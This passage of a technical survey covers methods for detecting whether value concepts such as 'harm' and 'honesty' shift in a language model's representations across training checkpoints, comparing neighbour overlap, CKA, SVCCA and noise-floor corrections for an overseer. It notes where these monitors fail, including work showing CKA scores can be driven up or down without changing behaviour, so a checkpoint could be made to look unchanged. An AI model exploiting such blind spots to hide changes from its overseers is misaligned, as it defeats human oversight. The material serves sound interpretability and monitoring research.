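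Temporal referencing needs a lot of text. Dubossarsky and colleagues left out words that occurred fewer than 100 times in their whole corpus. The smallest corpus in the German study had about a million words, which is about 3,300 answers of 300 words each. If one answer in 20 contains "harm", that gives only about 170 uses per checkpoint, so the overseer would need prompts that bring the word up or many more answers. Adding a round later also means retraining the embedding on all the text, which shifts the earlier vectors a little.

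Refusals can distort the result. If the fifth checkpoint declines more requests than the first, many of its uses of "harm" will come from stock apologies, and harm_r5 will move towards words such as "sorry" and "assist". The concept may be the same even though the word's use has changed. Retraining the embedding without the refusals is one way to check for this. Tagging some neutral words whose frequency changed by a similar amount also helps, as with the control words in sense injection.

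Assuming that context words are stable is riskier here than in historical work. Most of the vocabulary keeps its meaning over a few decades, but safety training acts on many related words at once. "Safe" and "risk" may drift along with "harm", and they are likely to be among its most common context words. The following invented counts show how often four context words occur near "harm" at two checkpoints.

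| Context word | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| risk | 50 | 50 |
| safe | 30 | 30 |
| injury | 10 | 20 |
| fraud | 10 | 0 |

By round 5, "harm" no longer occurs near "fraud", which is the narrowing that the overseer is worried about. But the cosine between the two columns of counts is 0.97, because "risk" and "safe" dominate both. If those two words have also narrowed to physical danger, their steady counts conceal a change. Without them, the cosine falls to 0.71. (A real embedding weights the counts, so its figures would differ.)

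The opposite error can also occur. If the model starts using "risk" mainly for financial risk, the word will appear near "harm" less often, and harm_r5 will move even though "harm" means what it did before. A sensible precaution is to track all the value terms as targets but leave them out of the context words, so that only neutral words serve as the shared reference between rounds. This loses information, since few neutral words are informative about harm.

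Sense injection could show whether the whole procedure is sensitive enough. The overseer would randomly split the first checkpoint's answers into two halves, label them as different rounds, and add to the second half sentences about inconvenience in which "harm" replaces "inconvenience". If the method misses this planted change, its failure to find one between real checkpoints is weak evidence that no change occurred. Periti and colleagues simulated change with similar word replacements, and also varied how closely the new word was related to the target.

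No published study appears to have tested temporal referencing on the outputs of successive checkpoints. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) tracks the text that AI agents write over successive runs. Its measures include the cosine distance between the counts of the 200 most common words in one run and those in the previous run. It also averages the embeddings of the texts in each run. These measures describe a run's text as a whole, so they can't show whether the use of a particular word has changed.

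### Counting shared neighbours

Gonen and colleagues compare a word's neighbours instead of its vectors. They list the k words closest to it in each space, using only words that occur in both vocabularies, and count how many appear on both lists. They rank words by this count, with the smallest first. Dividing the count by k gives the neighbour overlap:

overlap(w) = |N₁(w) ∩ N₂(w)| / k

N₁(w) and N₂(w) are the sets of w's neighbours in the two spaces. The overlap is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no word in common. Rotating a space doesn't change these sets, so the two spaces don't need to be aligned and can even have different numbers of dimensions.

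The researchers set k to 1,000 for vocabularies of 42,000 to 350,000 words because earlier work had found that long lists of neighbours vary less than short ones between training runs. To test the method's stability, they trained the embeddings twice on the same texts, ranked the words by apparent change each time, and measured how many of the top words the two rankings shared. They ran this test on tweets divided by the author's age, gender or occupation, by day of the week and, in French and Hebrew, by year.

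Neighbour overlap gave more consistent rankings than Procrustes alignment in every case, whether the comparison covered the top 10 words or the top 1,000. The advantage was substantial once k reached about 250. Excluding rarer words had little effect on the stability of neighbour overlap, but it did affect the stability of alignment.

A stable method can still be inaccurate. On the German cookery list, neighbour overlap had a correlation of 0.86 with the human ratings, compared with 0.80 for alignment. On the historical list, its correlation was only 0.59, compared with 0.81 for alignment. Gonen and colleagues caution that about 20 words per list are too few for a firm comparison.

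The method's clearest advantage is that its output is readable. The neighbours of "assist" included "points", "shutout" and "scored" in tweets by younger celebrities, and "coordinate", "deploy" and "locate" in tweets by older ones. Readers can see from these words that the younger group was writing about sport, without having to interpret a cosine.

The same kind of output would be useful for a value concept. The following table shows invented cosines between "honesty" and seven other words at two checkpoints.

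| Word | Cosine with "honesty", round 1 | Cosine with "honesty", round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| truthfulness | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| candour | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| sincerity | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| integrity | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| openness | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| tact | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| politeness | 0.41 | 0.70 |

With k = 5, the neighbours in round 1 are the first five words in the table. In round 5 they are truthfulness, sincerity, tact, politeness and integrity. Three words are on both lists, so the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. Tact and politeness have replaced candour and openness, which suggests that the model now represents "honesty" as closer to good manners.

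Some changes in the list are more informative than others. Candour dropped out because its cosine fell by 0.26. Openness dropped out even though its cosine rose slightly, because tact and politeness overtook it. Tact needed a rise of only 0.01 to match openness's original cosine and reach the edge of the list. The researcher should therefore read the cosines alongside the lists, especially when k is small.

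Schlechtweg and colleagues tested a measure that uses these cosines directly, called local neighbourhood distance. It takes every word on either list, as in the table, and computes the cosine distance between the two columns. In this example the result is only 0.025, because all the cosines are positive and most are similar. This value is hard to interpret without the values for other words. On the historical German list, the measure's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.62, against 0.72 for the cosine distance between aligned vectors. Schlechtweg and colleagues recommend the aligned distance wherever alignment is possible.

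### Choosing candidates and k for a checkpoint

Gonen and colleagues tested their method on embeddings trained on text, so using it to track value terms through a model's hidden states is an adaptation. It requires a fixed list of candidate neighbours, and vectors extracted from the same layer and the same sentences at every checkpoint. The model's token vocabulary makes a poor list because many tokens are only parts of words. A list for "honesty" should include words it might plausibly move towards, such as "politeness", "loyalty" and "obedience", since the method can only find neighbours that are on the list.

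With only 500 candidates, k cannot be 1,000, and a large k would be uninformative anyway. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected overlap between two unrelated sets of neighbours as k/(m − 1), where m is the number of items, including the word itself. For 500 items, this is 1% when k = 5 and 50% when k = 250. With k = 5, however, replacing a single neighbour changes the score by 0.2. A k of about 25 is a reasonable compromise, since the chance overlap is 5% and each replaced neighbour changes the score by 0.04.

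Scores from lists of different lengths aren't comparable at the same k. Shi and colleagues compared vision models' representations of images with language models' representations of the captions. At k = 10, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as they increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384. With more images, each item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the score depends on finer distinctions. The overlap stayed roughly stable when k grew in proportion to the number of images.

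The number of images hardly mattered for language models that differed only in their random seed. Checkpoints with a shared lineage may behave the same way, but the study did not test them on value terms.

How the vectors are prepared can matter even more. Shi and colleagues tested whether larger language models in the BLOOMZ family overlapped more with the vision models. At the middle layers, the correlation between model size and overlap was 0.84 when they clipped extreme values and scaled each vector to length 1, but −0.92 when they only scaled the vectors. A researcher should choose a preparation method before looking at any results and check whether the conclusion holds with a different one.

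### Vectors that are neighbours of everything

Some vectors, called "hubs", are among the nearest neighbours of many others, regardless of meaning. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, explain how hubs can arise. In a space with many dimensions, random points tend to be almost equally far apart. When they sampled 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions, most were around 25 and none was below 20. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest then becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, though it isn't close to any of them. A little noise can also change which points are nearest.

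They found such hubs when they compared language models' hidden states with one another, and also when they compared the vectors of the output vocabulary. (The models' own predictions have hubs too, but these are simply common words such as "the", which are often reasonable guesses.)

Hubs can distort neighbour overlap in either direction. If three of the five neighbours of "honesty" are hubs at both checkpoints, its overlap can't fall below 0.6, however much the concept changes. If fine-tuning creates a new hub, it will push an old neighbour off many lists at once and make unrelated words seem to have changed.

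Researchers can find hubs by counting how many candidates have each word among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k. Nielsen and colleagues used k = 10 and called any vector with a count of 100 or more a hub. Researchers can remove hubs from the candidate list at every checkpoint or correct the distances. One correction, local scaling, scales the distance between two points relative to how far each lies from its own neighbours. Nielsen and colleagues recommend some correction of this kind whenever researchers compare hidden states by distance.

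### When a whole neighbourhood moves

Neighbour overlap misses any change that a concept shares with its neighbours. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of "harm" are "injury", "damage", "cruelty", "danger" and "hurt", all with cosines above 0.8, while "inconvenience" has a cosine of 0.1 with "harm". Training then moves all six words together until each has a cosine of 0.7 with "inconvenience". "Harm" still has the same five neighbours, so the overlap is still 1, although the model now represents serious harm as much more like an inconvenience.

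Gonen and colleagues regard this insensitivity as a strength, because it may explain why names are not on their list of changed words. But it is a serious weakness for an overseer, because safety training is likely to move related value concepts together.

Increasing k would help only if "inconvenience" moved closer to "harm" than one of the old neighbours. Recording the cosines between "harm" and a fixed set of words outside its neighbourhood, such as "inconvenience", "rudeness" and "crime", is a more direct check. These cosines are within one space, so they need no alignment either. Mukherjee and colleagues used a score based on the same principle, which places a concept between two opposites.

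Rotation changes neither the overlap nor these extra cosines, so they would also fail to detect a round of training that rotated the hidden states without changing the later layers to match.

Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, compared checkpoints of a small OLMo 2 model without aligning them, using the overall shape of each checkpoint's set of vectors. They extracted vectors for 358 uses of everyday words such as "break" and "run" from example sentences, then summarised the clusters and loops that form as one links points farther and farther apart. During the main phase of pre-training, the shape drifted unevenly away from that of the untrained model. In the next phase, it settled as the developers reduced the size of the training steps to zero.

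This method tests for a difference in the structure of the whole set of vectors, but its summaries don't record which vector belongs to which word. If training swapped the vectors for "harm" and "help", the structure would be exactly the same, but the neighbour overlap of both words would drop.

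## Whole-space similarity measures: CKA and SVCCA

CKA and SVCCA compare two whole representation spaces, without anchors, neighbour lists or a chosen concept. The researcher runs the same n prompts through two checkpoints and collects one layer's hidden states in two matrices, X for the earlier checkpoint and Y for the later one. Each row is one prompt's hidden state, and each column is one coordinate across all the prompts. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher computes a single similarity score for the layer. For a model with 32 layers and 20 checkpoints, this gives a grid of 640 scores that shows which layers' hidden states changed and when, but doesn't measure harm or honesty.

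### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare neural networks. Their idea was to compare relations between prompts instead of comparing coordinates. The matrix K = XXᵀ has n rows and n columns, and its entry K_ij is the dot product of the hidden states for prompts i and j. The entry is large and positive if the earlier checkpoint represents the two prompts similarly. L = YYᵀ is the same table for the later checkpoint. Linear CKA treats each table as one long list of n² numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists:

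CKA = Σᵢⱼ K_ij L_ij / (√Σᵢⱼ K_ij² √Σᵢⱼ L_ij²)

The sum in the numerator equals tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), which in turn equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. The same score is therefore

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

which takes less memory when there are more prompts than dimensions.

The invariances follow from the first formula. A rotation preserves every dot product, so it leaves the table unchanged. Uniform scaling multiplies the whole table by a constant, which does not affect the cosine. Adding the same vector to every hidden state has no effect because centring removes it. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score.

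Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another kernel, or measure of similarity. The RBF kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), gives weight mainly to pairs of prompts that lie close together, and σ sets how close. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with the RBF and linear (dot-product) kernels in most of their experiments, and most later work has used the linear one.

### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

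Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a much older statistical method, finds a weighted sum of X's coordinates and a weighted sum of Y's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across the prompts, with correlation ρ₁. It then finds a second pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the first sum from its own space, and so on until the smaller space runs out of dimensions. The usual summary is the average of all the correlations.

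The correlations can be computed directly, without a search. Let Q_X be a matrix whose columns are orthonormal (at right angles and of length 1) and span the same space as the columns of X, and let Q_Y be the same for Y. Any weighted sum of X's coordinates, scaled to length 1, can be written Q_X a for some vector a of length 1, and any such sum for Y can be written Q_Y b. The correlation between the two is aᵀQ_XᵀQ_Y b, whose largest possible value is the largest singular value of Q_XᵀQ_Y. The remaining singular values are the remaining correlations.

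An invertible linear map changes X but not the space spanned by its columns, so CCA is invariant to every such map. This makes CCA uninformative when there are few prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 4,000 dimensions, the centred columns of X normally span every possible pattern of centred values across the prompts, and so do those of Y. All the correlations are then 1, even if one checkpoint is untrained. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every measure with this invariance has the same problem once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

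*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) adds a step before the correlation by applying singular value decomposition to each matrix and keeping only the largest components, enough to explain 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on what remains and averages the correlations. Raghu and colleagues reasoned that directions with little variance are mostly noise. In their experiments on small image networks, projecting a layer of 512 neurons onto the 25 most important directions that SVCCA found left the network's accuracy nearly unchanged, which gives some support for discarding much of a layer.

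Projection-weighted CCA, which Morcos (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced, keeps all the directions but gives them unequal weight. If hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's coordinates, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X, the score is

Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|

A direction gets more weight if it accounts for more of the activity in X. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two checkpoints can change the score. Rotating X can also change the score, because the sum of absolute values depends on the choice of axes.

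### When a small feature carries the concept

All these measures except plain CCA give more weight to directions with more variance, and a value concept may have little. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features. The first has variance 100 and encodes something like the format of the prompt. The second has variance 1 and encodes whether the prompt is harmful. If training leaves the first feature unchanged and replaces the second with unrelated noise of the same variance, the later checkpoint no longer represents harm at this layer.

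Per prompt, XᵀX and YᵀY are both diagonal matrices with entries 100 and 1, so each has Frobenius norm √(100² + 1²) = √10,001. The only non-zero entry of YᵀX is 100, for the feature that survived, so linear CKA is 100²/10,001 = 0.9999. The two canonical correlations are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The first feature explains 100/101 = 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA drops the second and returns 1. Projection-weighted CCA weights the features by their standard deviations, 10 and 1, and returns 10/11.

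| Measure | Transformations it ignores | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.9999 |
| Mean canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | Rotation and uniform scaling, and other invertible maps if they don't change which subspace it keeps | 1 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Uniform scaling | 0.91 |

CKA is so insensitive here because it squares the variances. If the surviving feature has variance V and the lost one has variance v, CKA is V²/(V² + v²). Losing a feature with a tenth of the surviving feature's variance lowers CKA only to 0.99, and losing one with half the variance lowers it to 0.8.

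Small changes to large features also barely lower CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses CKA to study how standing instructions alter a model's hidden states, shows that the drop in CKA grows with the square of the change, so halving a small change cuts the drop to about a quarter. The paper counts a layer as affected when its average CKA falls below 0.95. Losing the harm feature would lower CKA far too little to cross that threshold.

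Kornblith and colleagues weighted components by variance because networks trained from different random starts have similar largest components but differ in many of the small ones. A measure that treats all components equally mostly reflects those differences. Plain CCA does detect the lost harm feature, but its score would change just as much if the model lost a feature it never uses.

### Tests against what networks do

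Kornblith and colleagues tested how well the measures identify corresponding layers in different networks. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts, then looked for the layer in one copy that was most similar to each layer in another. The best match was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, but at most 15.1% with SVCCA and 11.1% with projection-weighted CCA. This result did much to make CKA popular. It is less relevant to checkpoints of shared lineage, because they come from a single random start and the researcher already knows which layers correspond.

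Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed a more demanding test, in which a good measure should give large differences between representations that work differently and small ones between those that work alike. They applied it to linear CKA, projection-weighted CCA and the Procrustes distance, the mismatch left after the best rotation.

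One experiment took the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. For each measure, the threshold for a noticeable change was the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random starts. CKA crossed its threshold only after 97% of the components were gone. By then, a linear probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% accuracy to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance crossed its threshold at about 85% of components deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. Projection-weighted CCA crossed at about 55%, when the probe's accuracy was 75%.

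They then built larger collections of representations. In each one, they chose the most accurate representation as a reference and measured every other representation's distance from it. They checked whether these distances ranked the representations in the same order as the differences in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| What varied between the representations | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
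|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Probe for matching questions with answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random start and layer | Probe for positive and negative reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted components | Probe for positive and negative reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds in pre-training and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
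| Random seeds in pre-training and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The fourth row is the closest to an overseer's situation, because all 100 models started from the same pre-trained BERT. They performed about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on misleading ones ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary pairs only, so the hidden states carried some information about a failure that those inputs did not cause. CKA was the weakest of the three measures here. The last two rows show that this success did not extend to other kinds of failure.

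They attribute CKA's weakness to its emphasis on the largest singular values. The Procrustes distance emphasizes these values less, and they recommend it as a generally reliable measure. In the two-feature example, it would be 1% of its maximum, compared with 0.01% for one minus CKA, so it would also be easy to overlook.

CKA can err in the other direction too. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when one takes two identical sets of hidden states and moves part of one set a long way in a single direction. If a share ρ of the hidden states stays put and the rest move ever further, CKA approaches

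(ρ/(1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖²/s) · √D

Here m is the average of the hidden states that don't move, s is the average squared length of all the hidden states before the move, and D is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the hidden states occupy. The formula also holds when only one hidden state moves relative to the others. With 10,001 prompts, a participation ratio of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical length, CKA falls towards 0.001, although the other 10,000 hidden states don't change. Checking for unusually long hidden states, or scaling every hidden state to length 1, guards against this.

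The result also applies to a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. Training could move the representations of all the harmful prompts away from those of the harmless ones along a direction that the next layer's weights map to zero. The same linear classifier would still separate the two groups with the same margin, and the rest of the network would work as before, but CKA could fall almost to zero.

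Davari and colleagues also optimised networks directly to raise or lower their CKA scores, and could change the scores greatly in either direction while barely changing the networks' behaviour. Ordinary training doesn't optimise for CKA scores, so this result matters most if somebody has a reason to make a checkpoint look unchanged.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers the CKA between them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks computing the same function can have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reset a layer of a trained network, either to its weights from before training or to new random ones, and measured how much accuracy the network lost. CKA distinguished the two kinds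 of reset, but it predicted the accuracy less well than activation disagreement or Jensen–Shannon divergence did.

### Too few prompts for the dimensions

CKA has a milder form of the problem that makes CCA useless with few prompts. The diagonal of K holds each prompt's dot product with itself, which is always positive. In a space with many dimensions, the hidden states of unrelated prompts are nearly at right angles once centred, so the diagonal entries are much larger than the rest. Both checkpoints' tables are then nearly diagonal, and the cosine between them is high whatever the checkpoints represent.

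For two unrelated matrices of random numbers with n prompts and p dimensions, linear CKA is about p/(n + p). With 500 prompts and 4,000 dimensions, that is 0.89. Real hidden states usually occupy fewer dimensions than they have coordinates, so the inflation is smaller, but it can still be severe. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) reports a CKA of 0.98 between blocks of a trained GPT-2 Large and blocks of a GPT-2 Small with random weights. The researchers plotted the similarity tables and traced the high score to the entries that compare each input with itself.

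The usual correction sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts for the centring. Writing K̃ and L̃ for the uncentred tables with zeros on the diagonal, and **1** for a column of n ones, it replaces the numerator of CKA with

(1/(n(n − 3))) · [tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) **1**ᵀK̃L̃**1**]

and makes the same replacement in the two factors of the denominator, using K̃ twice or L̃ twice. The corrected score for unrelated representations should be close to 0 and can be slightly negative. A simple check is to shuffle the rows of Y so that each prompt's hidden state at one checkpoint meets a different prompt's at the other. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) ran this check on the corrected score with 25,000 inputs and up to 2,048 dimensions, and got no more than 0.00054.

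SVCCA needs a similar check. If truncation keeps 600 components at each checkpoint for 1,000 prompts, the two 600-dimensional subspaces lie in a 999-dimensional space and must share at least 201 dimensions. At least 201 of the 600 correlations will therefore be 1, regardless of how similar the representations are.

Even with a correction for bias, CKA needs enough prompts. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models settled at about 10,000 images, while a narrow RBF kernel needed about 30,000 because it depends more on individual images. Keeping only some of the coordinates saves memory, but *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the score corrected for the number of inputs then underestimates similarity if the sampled coordinates are few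 relative to the dimensions that the data occupy. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes a distance whose square researchers can estimate without bias from samples of both inputs and coordinates.

Published scores are often hard to compare because they come from different versions of the same measure. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) examines the code behind five papers and uses 12 names to distinguish their variants of CKA. The variants gave widely different scores on the same pair of datasets, and converting one scale to another did not reconcile them. Comparing scores across a series of checkpoints therefore requires one variant and one set of prompts throughout.

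### Aiming the measures at a value concept

The simplest way to use CKA to study harm is to choose prompts about harm, including both harmful and harmless prompts on the same topics. If every prompt were harmful, centring would subtract whatever the prompts have in common, including their harmfulness. The score would then reflect how the checkpoints distinguish fraud from violence, and a checkpoint that had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones could still score 1. Shared wording can also inflate CKA, just as it inflated the probes' scores. One remedy is to regress each table of dot products on a table of word overlap between the prompts and compare the residuals.

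*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) applied CKA to particular kinds of factual knowledge in this way, using prompts about one factual relation at a time to compare transformers with state-space models, a different architecture. To keep the largest components from dominating the score, the researchers first whitened the hidden states, rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance. They estimated the rescaling from general data, since estimating it separately for each relation would have erased the structure they wanted to compare. In the two-feature example, whitening lowers CKA from 0.9999 to 0.5. Whitening also magnifies directions that contain only noise, so it suits sets of general text large enough to estimate the small variances well.

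Another option is to subtract the change on a matched neutral set from the change on the harm set. If one minus CKA is 0.07 on the harm set and 0.03 on the neutral set, the excess is 0.04. The sets should have the same number of prompts, because the bias depends on that number, and should match in length, format and variety. Even then, the excess could arise because the sets differ in variance along the directions that training changed.

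The overseer can also project the hidden states onto a few concept directions before computing CKA. For seven harm categories, this means comparing XW with YW, where W is a matrix whose seven orthonormal columns span the seven directions. The projection removes most of the large features that have nothing to do with harm. It also shrinks the bias, since unrelated random data score only about 0.01 with 500 prompts in seven dimensions. With a single direction, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the prompts' projections at the two checkpoints. In the two-feature example this is 0, as it should be, because the harm feature has gone. The unsquared correlation is more informative because its sign shows whether harmful and harmless prompts have swapped places.

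A concept that has moved to another axis will look lost if the directions are fixed, so the comparison is worth repeating with re-extracted directions. No published study appears to have tested the neutral subtraction or the projection on value concepts across successive checkpoints.

*GRAFT* (2026) computed CKA separately for each concept and argues that another measure, spectral torsion, is much better at telling concepts apart. The paper compared four instruction-tuned models with versions that had also gone through preference training, using 20,439 prompts that cover seven values. Torsion concerns how unevenly the change between versions is spread across directions. It was 20 to 46 times larger for value concepts than for factual ones, and three control comparisons suggested that this difference was specific to alignment training. The paper calls torsion eight times as "concept-discriminative"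 as CKA because torsion's coefficient of variation across concepts (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.64, compared with 0.08 for CKA.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because a coefficient of variation measures how much a score differs between concepts, not whether those differences are right. It also depends on where the scale's zero is. Three concepts with CKA scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 have a coefficient of 0.02, but the same scores expressed as one minus CKA are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, with a coefficient of 0.54. Similarity scores near 1 will therefore seem to distinguish concepts poorly compared with almost any measure of change. *GRAFT*'s other figure, an AUC of 0.89 for torsion, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the scale. The comparison covers only the start and end of preference training in four pairs of models, so it cannot show when a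 concept changed.

It also found that safe prompts produced larger changes than unsafe ones in all four pairs, even after controlling for prompt length and shared vocabulary. Using only unsafe prompts could therefore miss much of what preference training does.

### Finding the layers and stages that changed

These measures have been most useful for locating change within a network. For two image networks, Raghu and colleagues compared every layer at every stage of training with every layer of the finished network. The layers mostly reached their final form in order from input to output, except for the very top ones. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) used CKA to study networks that lose an old skill while learning a new one, and traced the loss mainly to the deeper layers.

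The same approach works on language models and related models. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used CKA on OLMo 2 and found most of the change in the last few layers. *VLA-Trace* (2026) computes a "checkpoint-drift CKA" for models that control robots from images and instructions. At each layer, it compares two checkpoints separately on the image tokens, the text tokens and both together. It uses neutral descriptions instead of prompts that make the robot act, so that prompt format does not affect the result. It reports the average over layers, but an overseer looking for the layers that changed would want the score for each layer.

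Each layer should also be compared with the same layer at the other checkpoint, not with whichever layer gives the best score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether vision and language models grow more alike as they get larger, using the best-matching pair of layers. CKA's upward trend largely disappeared once the researchers corrected for the scores that randomly paired inputs produce. Shi and colleagues argue that searching for the best pair can itself create an upward trend, because the highest of many chance scores is high, and more so for some models than for others. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85.

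*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) compares training stages using the technique that Ashoff and Rodu used to summarise clusters and loops in OLMo 2's vectors. Malhotra and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. At each checkpoint, they took the last-token hidden states for 750 prompts at five layers and measured how much the pattern of loops had changed since the previous checkpoint.

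The representations changed in an early burst, which peaked at about step 20 of 300 in Gemma-3-1B. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, more of the change fell in the first third of training than would be expected if the checkpoints were in random order. The burst is weak evidence about harm in particular, because it looked almost the same for all three kinds of training data. The three kinds differed only towards the end, mostly in how far the representations had moved rather than in which direction. Training on harmless answers generally moved them furthest.

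Simpler statistics, such as the movement of the average hidden state, also detected the burst, but they soon returned to their earlier level while the loops kept changing. Malhotra and colleagues take this as evidence that persistent homology picks up something extra. What it picks up is unclear, because the method discards which point belongs to which prompt. CKA keeps that information, but they do not compare the two methods. The three base models refused only about 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout, so the reorganisation had no visible effect on their refusals. Only Phi-3, which had already been instruction-tuned, changed noticeably, with refusal rates of 8% to 40%.

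An overseer can use a grid of CKA scores to decide, with little computation, where to look more closely. If the scores fall at layers 20 to 26 between the second and third rounds of training, those layers and rounds are good places to re-extract the harm direction and compare it between neighbouring checkpoints. Layers with high scores still need a few spot checks, since a score of 0.9999 can occur even when a small feature has been completely lost.

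## Separating real change from noise

If a researcher re-extracts the harm direction after each round of training, the direction will almost always have turned a little, and so will a direction for formality. A method's noise floor is the apparent change it produces when the concept has not changed. A measured shift means little until the researcher compares it with that floor. To find the floor, the researcher runs the whole procedure on a comparison in which the concept can't have changed or had no reason to.

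### Laws of change in shuffled text

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) showed in *Outta Control* what can happen without such a comparison. They tested three proposed laws of semantic change: Hamilton and colleagues' laws of conformity and innovation, and a law that two of the three researchers had helped propose, which holds that words typical of their category change less.

They measured change in the 10,000 most frequent words of English fiction from 1900 to 1999, then repeated the measurement after shuffling the texts across decades, the same control used in the later tests of temporal referencing. Shuffling reduced the average measured change but didn't bring it to zero. The correlation between a word's frequency and its measured change was almost the same in the real decades (−0.748) and the shuffled ones (−0.747).

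The table gives the share of the variance in measured change that each set of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Frequency and number of senses | 68% | 60% |
| Frequency and typicality | 65% | 60% |

Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that the laws, in their strong form, are largely artefacts. Frequency probably does affect how fast words change, but much less than Hamilton and colleagues' results suggested. A word's number of senses is so closely tied to its frequency that it showed no independent effect. The real decades showed more change than the shuffled ones, so the embeddings detected some real change, but noise alone reproduced most of the pattern that the laws describe.

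The cause is sampling error. Let x and y be two estimates of the same word's vector from independent samples of text, each scaled to length 1. Because they have the same mean, the expected value of ‖x − y‖² is twice the sum of the variances of the coordinates. And because both have length 1, ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y). Together these give

E[1 − cos(x, y)] = Σᵢ Var(xᵢ)

The expected cosine distance between two estimates of an unchanged vector equals the total sampling variance. A rare word occurs in fewer contexts, so its estimated vector varies more from sample to sample and seems to change more.

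The researchers confirmed this with 30 random samples of text from a single year, 1999. When the vectors were raw counts of neighbouring words, the correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.915. Weighting the counts by how far they exceeded chance weakened the correlation to −0.295. Compressing the weighted counts to 300 dimensions strengthened it again, to −0.793, because compression distorted the vectors of rare words more than those of common words. They also found similar results for skip-gram.

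This weakens the argument that frequent words make good Procrustes anchors because their meanings are more stable. Their vectors are also more precise, which is still a good reason to choose them.

### Two halves of the prompts

Running a saved checkpoint twice on the same prompts gives the same harm direction, so it doesn't show the noise that comes from the choice of prompts. A different set of harmful and harmless prompts would have given a somewhat different direction.

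Suppose the true direction has length 1, and the choice of prompts adds an error of length 0.5 at right angles to it. Each estimate then has length √(1² + 0.5²) = √1.25. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors from two separate sets of prompts are usually close to perpendicular to each other, so the dot product of the two estimates is about 1 and their cosine is about

1/(√1.25 × √1.25) = 0.8

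A cosine of 0.8 looks like a turn of 37 degrees, but here it is the expected result for a direction that hasn't moved.

Psychologists correct for a similar problem in test scores with split-half reliability, and the method carries over. The researcher randomly divides the prompts into halves A and B and extracts a direction from each half at each checkpoint. The cosine between the two directions at one checkpoint is the reliability, r_0 for the starting checkpoint and r_k for checkpoint k. If a_0 is the direction from half A at the starting checkpoint and b_k the direction from half B at checkpoint k, the corrected cosine is

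c = cos(a_0, b_k) / √(r_0 r_k)

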